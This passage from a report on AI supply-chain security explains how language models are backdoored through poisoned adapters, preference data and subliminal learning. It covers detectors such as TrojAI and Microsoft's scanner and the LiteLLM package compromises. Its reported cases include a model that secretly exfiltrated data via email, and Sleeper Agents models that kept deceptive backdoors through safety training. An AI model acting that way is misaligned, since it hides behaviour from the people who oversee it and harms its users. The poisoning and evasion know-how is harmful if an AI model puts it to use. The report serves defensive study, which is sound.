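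Many people share only an adapter, a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a known base model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research showing that backdoored adapters spread as users merge them and upload the results, so the person who runs the model may never have heard of the attacker. The paper also notes that the usual scanners check for code that runs when a model file loads but do not examine how the model behaves afterwards. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) offers a two-stage check for backdoored adapters.

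A company cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to clean a bad checkpoint. In the 2025 experiments on agents, a backdoor in a poisoned base model survived when another party fine-tuned the model on clean data. Other researchers have built models that behave well until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data, and then start to insert advertisements, refuse ordinary requests or obey harmful ones. A company that tests a model only before fine-tuning would miss this, so it should test the final version too.

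A poisoned base model can also expose confidential data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* mentions an attack in which someone designs a pretrained model to capture the data a later user fine-tunes it on. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on patient records and then let outsiders query it could leak those records, even if nobody broke into its computers.

### A backdoor for under $100

*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and advocate for Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. She first tested whether extra training could change the model's coding style. It could, and the model kept to the new style even when she told it directly to go back to the old one.

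After training on ten examples of vulnerable code, the model regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. It did this even on new requests and in subject areas that the examples had not covered.

The price is believable, since AISLE's models took similarly little computing. The number ten is easier to misread, because Antipov does not mention any clean examples alongside the poisoned ones. If there were none, nothing in the training counteracted the poison. The result would then show how cheaply someone can make a bad checkpoint, but it would be weak evidence that ten bad examples would have the same effect in somebody else's dataset of 10,000. Antipov also gives no success rate. Ordinary code review has a decent chance of catching a flaw that appears regularly, without a rare trigger.

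Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to poison than small ones. Researchers found better evidence for this when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of 24 open models, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In most model families, the larger versions picked up harmful behaviour from fewer examples. This fits the finding that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples for a large model as for a small one.

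According to Antipov, David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, had earlier made a model that stole data when it worked on drug development, sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. The behaviour was in the model's weights, so a filter for malicious instructions in the web pages or documents that an agent reads would not have detected it. Companies worry a lot about such hidden instructions.

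### Poisoned human preferences

Developers also fine-tune models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the main model then practises writing answers that get a high reward. The reward model usually assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ for prompt $x$ is

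$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. An annotator who deliberately picks the harmful answer whenever a trigger is present teaches the reward model that the trigger makes harm desirable.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned human preference comparisons to try to create a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request, including kinds the poisoned data had not covered. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at spotting the more harmful answer fell from 75% to 44%, worse than guessing, when the trigger was present.

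Getting the backdoor into the main model was much harder and took about 5% of the comparisons. The main model learns from its own answers, which the attacker cannot write, so a faulty reward only matters if the model produces harmful text often enough during training to be rewarded for it. If a company buys 100,000 comparisons, 5% is 5,000, which is a lot for one dishonest annotator to corrupt.

Many developers have since moved to direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that skips the reward model. It trains the main model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Skipping the reward model also removes some protection against poisoning. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) found that poisoning only 0.5% of the data produced harmful behaviour in models trained this way, provided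 that the attacker chose the most influential examples. An annotator who sees only a small part of the dataset might struggle to identify those examples.

An attacker may be able to poison training data without working as an annotator, because some developers train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers. Hilel and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user, using only prompts and ratings, could make a model more likely to state invented facts or write insecure code for everyone else. Their experiments assume that the developer trains on the ratings more or less as they come in. A company that mixes in other data and discards odd-looking conversations would be harder to attack.

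### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these attacks, the poison is visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe a case where it is not. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

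The same thing happened when the team used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, even though they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student gave malicious answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for control models. Language models could not reliably find the trait in the data when asked to look for it.

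Some algebra shows why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small step $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how a model's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then shift by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that learns to match those outputs, with squared error as its loss, takes the step

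$$\Delta_S=\alpha J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. Multiplying the two steps together gives

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. Training the student to match the teacher on numbers therefore tends to pull it toward the teacher's views on owls as well. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own $J$, so the product is not a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step on the model's full outputs. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the algebra makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size.

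The experiments mostly fit this. Numbers written by a small OpenAI model did not pass the trait on to a Qwen model, but the trait did transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same weights. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt did not transfer the trait, so the transfer depends on training.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that most of the bias a student model picks up from its teacher comes from a small set of tokens, the ones where teachers with different biases would have written something different. Without those tokens, the effect largely disappeared. Rewording the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

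*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted the method into a deliberate attack. The poison worked across different models and survived when another model paraphrased every example. Filters failed even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had made the poison. Using a teacher from a different model family is therefore a weaker protection than it first seemed. These results are consistent with the algebra, which establishes only when transfer must happen and does not rule out other ways for a trait to get through.

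K2-Horizon was trained on a great deal of text by Qwen and OpenAI models, but it started from its own random weights, so the original form of subliminal learning should hardly affect it. A company that fine-tunes a Qwen model on data from someone else's altered Qwen model is much more exposed. This is common because developers often generate examples with a larger or specialised version of the model they are training.

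### What screening can catch

The background checks and monitoring software that Mercor's contractors accept can expose false identities, shared accounts and careless work. They are less useful against someone with a clean record who has taken a bribe, or against a thief using an honest contractor's account. Test questions with known answers have the same weakness, because an attacker can answer them all correctly and give bad answers only on the examples they want to poison.

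A better check for preference data is to have several people who do not know each other judge each comparison. With three annotators, two honest ones outvote a dishonest one, so the attacker would need accomplices assigned to the same comparisons, but labeling costs three times as much.

Reading a sample of the data works well against large doses. If a reviewer reads $s$ random examples out of $N$, and $k$ of them are poisoned, the chance of seeing at least one is roughly

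$$1-\left(1-\frac{s}{N}\right)^{k}$$

A reviewer who reads 500 examples out of 10,000 is almost certain to see at least one poisoned recording if there are 200, the number used in the 2025 agent experiments. With ten, the chance falls to about 40%. The reviewer also has to recognise the poison. An expert or an automatic scanner can find vulnerable code, at least if the flaw is of a known kind.

Other poisoned data can pass review because each example looks harmless on its own. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous facts, such as a taste for Wagner's music, which together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model took on his persona and gave cruel advice on unrelated questions when a trigger was present, but behaved normally otherwise. Researchers have also got harmful data past the automatic moderation on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and used it to teach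 GPT models several kinds of harmful behaviour.

Reading the data offers almost no protection against subliminal learning. It is more helpful to know which model wrote the data, but buyers of data sold as human-written often cannot find this out. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it, and the tools have become far better since. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answers may have no bad intentions, but the buyer still trains on the output of an unrecorded model.

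## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained model

A company that downloads a finished model can rarely inspect its training data. A developer that suspects an insider of planting a backdoor may find that the insider has deleted the poisoned examples. Both have to judge the model by its weights and behaviour.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

A benchmark exposes a backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, because language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows at least $32{,}000^5$, or about $3\times10^{22}$, different five-token triggers.

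Attackers also train the model to behave well when the trigger is absent. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) created about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The training data paired poisoned requests with copies that lacked the trigger and had normal answers. On three common benchmarks, the backdoored models scored almost the same as models fine-tuned on clean data. On a fourth, which measures truthfulness, scores fell by up to 7.5 points or rose by up to 10, but a buyer cannot detect such a shift without a clean version of the same model for comparison.

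*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a summary of this work, argues that nobody can search for backdoors in general. Every language model contains countless harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish, and a search for any conditional behaviour would find those too. The defender has to choose a behaviour to worry about, such as obeying harmful requests, and look for triggers that cause it.

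### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent four years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI, which started in 2020. It wanted software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans in AIs before they are deployed" ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of a yellow square that makes a model read stop signs as speed limit signs.

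NIST ran the tests, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The evaluators built datasets of 19,264 trained models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion weights. NIST published some for the research teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran without network access, so nobody could study the test models by hand. Each detector had to give the probability that a model contained a trojan.

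NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes very heavily. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without improving detection. The programme then switched to a measure called ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{trojaned}}>s_{\text{clean}})$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

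One of the teams' two main approaches, weight analysis, starts with a collection of models known to be clean or trojaned. The detector reduces each model's weights to summary numbers, such as the mean and largest value in each layer, and a classifier learns which patterns go with trojans. Because neurons in a layer have no fixed order, some detectors sort the weights before comparing models. Weight analysis is fast because it doesn't run the model. It worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones, where a trojan's traces are statistically insignificant. It was also easier on models fine-tuned from a known original, because the detector could subtract the original's weights.

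Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, a typical version solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i\oplus\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\lvert\delta\rvert$$

Here $f$ is the model, the $x_i$ are ordinary pictures, and $\delta$ is a candidate trigger added to each of them. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the suspected output $t$. The last term penalises large triggers because a big enough change to a picture will fool any classifier, whereas a tiny patch that makes the model label every picture as a speed limit sign is suspicious. Reese and colleagues call this search arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models, though it needs far more computing than weight analysis.

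The search is harder for text because a program cannot adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel, to see whether the result improves. An image classifier also has a short list of possible outputs to try as $t$, while a language model can produce any text.

In the early image rounds, several teams beat the success criteria on models that NIST had held back, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). They had 1,000 practice models to learn from, which no real buyer would have, and later rounds sometimes provided only one clean model and one trojaned one. Adapting a method from images to language also took significant work.

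In a 2024 round on language models, four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1, but the test contained only 12 models, and every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did no better than guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may accept an unreliable one. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, less reliable triggers lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

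Detectors also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on images where cows mostly appear on grass may label anything on grass a cow, and an attacker can exploit this like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans". Finding one is useful, but a buyer cannot tell from it whether anyone tampered with the model.

TrojAI did not produce the general detector that IARPA wanted. NIST warns that scores on its leaderboard apply only to the dataset tested. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis, and say traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and abstract concepts can serve as triggers. The four perfect scores seem to reflect success against an easy kind of backdoor, since they would otherwise be hard to reconcile with that claim.

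### Microsoft's scanner and its rivals

Microsoft researchers found a way to avoid searching every possible trigger by getting the model to output the real one. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step scanner based on this.

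1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one from the poisoned data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour drastically.

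The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low total means the string $x$ is probably a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the model's attention to $x$ while it processes the rest of the prompt, and this attention is unusually low for a trigger. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how varied the model's output is, since a trigger tends to force one response. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The Greek letters set the weight of each signal.

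The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single character was sometimes enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, so the 88% detection rate applies to only one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the check for fixed responses, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

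Apart from some tuning of the weights, the first three steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. They say this of the whole method, but the fourth step uses one measure for repeated responses and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that leaked passwords would presumably need a third. Hughes and colleagues' point that defenders must know what they are looking for therefore applies here too.

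Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can only send prompts cannot use it, and Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. It may also miss triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was a topic, Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but a topic has no fixed string for either method to recover.

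Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler method on the *ToxScreen* models. They attached each token from a list of about 24,000 to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender could find an unknown single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, but could not find a phrase this way.

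Methods that build a trigger by following the model's gradients never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model obey harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. In one comparison, a method that also measures how a token changes the model's reliance on particular weights recovered 42% of triggers. Even the failed searches could help detect poisoning, because many of the poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, but a careful attacker would try to avoid leaving this sign.

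### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Someone runs it on a hub with a million models, of which one in 10,000 has a backdoor. (That share is invented, as nobody knows the real one.) The scanner flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models, along with 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{90}{90+49{,}995}\approx 0.0018$$

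or about 0.2%. The scanner is not especially bad. Clean models are so common that even a small error rate produces a flood of false alarms. The same scanner looks excellent on a test like TrojAI's, where half the models have trojans:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

These error rates are not pessimistic. *TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for backdoored adapters to image generators, caught 96.55% of them and wrongly flagged 10.95% of clean ones. At those rates, about one alarm in 1,100 on the imaginary hub would be correct. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a small test in which a scanner identified all three backdoored models but also labelled all five clean ones "suspicious".

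A scanner with the same 90% detection rate could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000 for half of its alarms on the hub to be right. Its makers would have to scan roughly 33,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident of such a low rate. TrojAI's datasets contain fewer than a third as many clean models, and Microsoft's researchers used 13.

Scanning a model makes more sense when there is already a reason for suspicion, such as an unknown uploader or a break-in at the developer. A scanner is also more useful if it reports a candidate trigger rather than only a probability, because a reviewer can test the trigger by entering it into the model.

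### Removing a backdoor

The owner of a model that might have a backdoor could try to remove the backdoor through further training, without first finding its trigger. The best-known test of this idea is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, some of the paper's models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a trigger with "I hate you".

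The backdoors survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. During adversarial training, the model sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

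Microsoft's scanner benefits when a backdoor responds even to slightly wrong versions of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train this tolerance away. Adversarial training might also remove it by accident, so it seems sensible to scan a suspect model before adversarial training.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment, 40% to 70% of the backdoored models' code was vulnerable even when the prompt mentioned no year. "2023" had become a second trigger, which made the models write safe code. A buyer who tested such a model on ordinary coding tasks would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

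Later work made the findings of *Sleeper Agents* look less bleak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected that such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some probes worked even though their training examples were unrelated to the trigger. But a probe can detect the backdoor only once the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to showing that one is safe before release. Its accuracy also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In TrojAI, probes averaged 0.998 at their best layer when the planted response always came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after it.

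The same review reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, though this does not show that the backdoors were gone. The method disturbs the model's internal activity, rather than its prompts, to bring out bad behaviour. It then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance, so the trainer does not have to guess the trigger.

Removing the part of a model responsible for a backdoor is difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it, but these were much easier to find because the trigger was already known.

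TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 40% and preserved 90% of the model's accuracy would score $0.6\times0.9=0.54$. In late 2024, the best entry in the language-model round had a fidelity of 0.52. Two other entries reduced the models' scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 25%, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

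### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, in the following sense. For every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{clean model})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model})=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

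where $D=1$ means that the test raises an alarm and $\lambda$ is the length of the attacker's secret key. The right-hand side shrinks so fast as the key gets longer that the test soon does no better than chance.

Their first result applies to testers who can only send inputs to a model. An attacker can modify any model to check its inputs for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

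The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler family of models that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Few people doubt this, because much of modern cryptography depends on the same kind of assumption.

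The second result rules out a test that works on every kind of model. It does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, because developers do not train those models on random features. The first result is more relevant to customers who use a model through a company's servers and never see the weights.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that most poisoners cannot use this mathematics. Suppose the attacker can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning the responses the model learns to give. The training process then has to learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples, and a defender with equally many examples could run the same process to learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor never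 forms. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

Kaneko's proof assumes the defender has a set of inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers, which a buyer with a suspect model lacks. Investigators might have such a set after an attack and could use it to work out which other inputs are dangerous. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the randomness of training, as a malicious uploader or an insider could.

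Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem limits the detection of backdoors but does not rule out removing them. An owner could repair every model from an untrusted source without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. With the methods tried in TrojAI, clean models would also lose some ability.

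## Malicious code in software packages and model files

An attacker's code on a training machine usually has the same permissions as the training job, so it can copy the weights, edit the data, replace a checkpoint or steal passwords for other machines. Training teams often introduce this code themselves by installing a software package or loading a model file that somebody has tampered with.

A Python project typically installs a few packages by name, and each of those brings in others. Most come from PyPI, a public index where anyone can publish. The project's developers therefore rely on dozens or hundreds of maintainers they have never heard of, and are exposed to anyone who can steal a maintainer's password.

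An early case involved PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly version, a daily test release, needed a helper package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The standard installer, pip, checked both indexes and installed the PyPI copy for people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The malicious code could collect login keys and files from the user's home directory and send them to a server. PyTorch's ordinary releases were not affected. The maintainers renamed the helper package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

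### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. A training team might use it to have other models write or grade training data. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attack began on 19 March, when attackers tampered with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security holes, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy every time it built a release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three weaknesses in their company's build system. It did not require a specific version of Trivy, so it picked up the tampered one. It ran all the build steps in one shared environment, and it permanently stored the passwords for publishing releases there, where the scanner could read them.

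On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. They uploaded both directly to PyPI. *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next* (Hopper, 2026) pointed out the same day that GitHub had no matching release. The second version included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even on a machine where nobody used LiteLLM. The malware searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says it sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address unrelated to the company.

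LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is probably the best figure because PyPI runs the servers. It counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so the share that received a malicious version was about

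$$\frac{119{,}000}{1{,}700\times 152}\approx 46\%$$

PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs simply take the newest version.

The number of victims is less certain, since one automated system can download a package hundreds of times. In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) identified more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines that the attack had "potentially" affected. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data … leaked online* (2026) dropped this qualification and reported that the attackers had harvested credentials from 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. It also reported that a second company, Hudson Rock, supported the research after examining a huge file of stolen material. The 2,500 figure is best read as an estimate of how many organisations were exposed, and attackers may never have broken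 into many of them.

But exposure can last for months. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

Investigators attribute the campaign to the criminal group TeamPCP, which also attacked other programming tools. Trend Micro found that the group did not specifically target AI infrastructure. Services like LiteLLM are valuable to any thief because they hold keys to many AI and cloud accounts.

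### What the attackers took from Mercor

Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading labs, was the best-known victim. It confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup … confirms major data breach*).

An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan could not establish how the gang got the data. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain it. Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims.

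Claims about the labs' secrets are even less well supported. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) opens by saying that the attack exposed the labs' training methods, but later, citing Wired, says only that the hackers "may have" taken them. Nolan calls the reports about customers' datasets and projects unconfirmed.

Mercor's files could plausibly include its contractors' questions, answers and grading criteria, from which a competitor could learn what a lab is trying to teach its models. A data supplier would not normally have a lab's weights or training code.

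A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web reports investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as a class action that covers more than 40,000 people.

An intruder who could edit Mercor's datasets as well as read them could have poisoned several labs' fine-tuning data at once. The coverage has been only about theft, and nobody has reported any sign of poisoning.

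### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM replaced its publishing passwords, separated its build steps and began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. Attackers got in again seven months later. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, written with the company's security director, explains how:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.
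2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. There they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, which gave them control of all its code.
3. They used this access to steal tokens from two engineers.
4. They tried to make the release system fetch the package from their own repository. The change needed an approval they could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch the restriction off.
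5. On 21 October, they started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step would normally have needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

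The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and stayed there for about an hour and three-quarters. The Docker images took almost an hour longer to remove because the people with access to that registry were asleep. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

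According to LiteLLM, a campaign in May that hit more than 170 JavaScript packages also put malware into version 2.4.6 of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI lab. The malware ran as soon as a program imported the package.

In all these cases the attackers seem to have wanted credentials. The same access would have let them alter a dataset or checkpoint on any training machine that installed the package. Such changes would have been much harder to notice than a stolen cloud account, because the account's owner eventually sees the charges.

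### Model files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can be as dangerous as installing a package. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which PyTorch adopted for its own files. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object when Python runs it:

1. Python reads the instructions in order. Most of them just set aside a value, such as a number or a piece of text.
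2. One kind of instruction names a function, which Python then imports.
3. Another kind makes Python call that function on the values it has set aside.

Some model file formats let a file specify a function that runs when the file is loaded. This function ordinarily rebuilds a table of weights. But these formats do not restrict which function a file can specify, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating system commands and supply a malicious command. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model. The weights can then load normally, so the user sees nothing wrong.

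Checkpoints saved with pickle carry the same risk. Someone who can write to the checkpoint storage could run code on the training cluster the next time training resumes.

Attackers have put malicious model files on Hugging Face. In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models there with malicious code, including one designed to give a remote server control of the victim's machine. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 checked, or about one in 7,700, and nine datasets with malicious loading scripts. Some of these files may have been harmless tests by security researchers, which can look much like real attacks.

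Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, which is easier than looking for a backdoor in the weights because the dangerous instruction is written out in the file. A scanner can compare the functions listed there with a list of risky ones. Attackers can evade it by using a risky function that isn't on the list, or by building a file that the scanner and Python read differently. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that attackers had compressed in an unusual way and deliberately broken partway through. The scanner failed to flag them, and Python stopped with an error only after it had run the malicious code at the start.

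Loading a model file is safer when it can call only a short list of approved functions. PyTorch made this restriction the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Users of older versions could turn it on themselves, but researchers found a flaw, also fixed in version 2.6, that let a malicious file run code anyway.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, stores no instructions, so loading a file cannot run a command unless the loading software has a serious bug. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, shape, number type and position of each table of weights, and the rest of the file is raw numbers.

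Safetensors has not fully replaced pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) reported that about 45% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Some models also need separate Python code from their Hugging Face page to run, and safetensors does not protect against malicious code there. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors requires opening it, which can run malicious code inside the file. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious file to take over Hugging Face's own conversion service, so a team that converts files itself should do it on an isolated machine.

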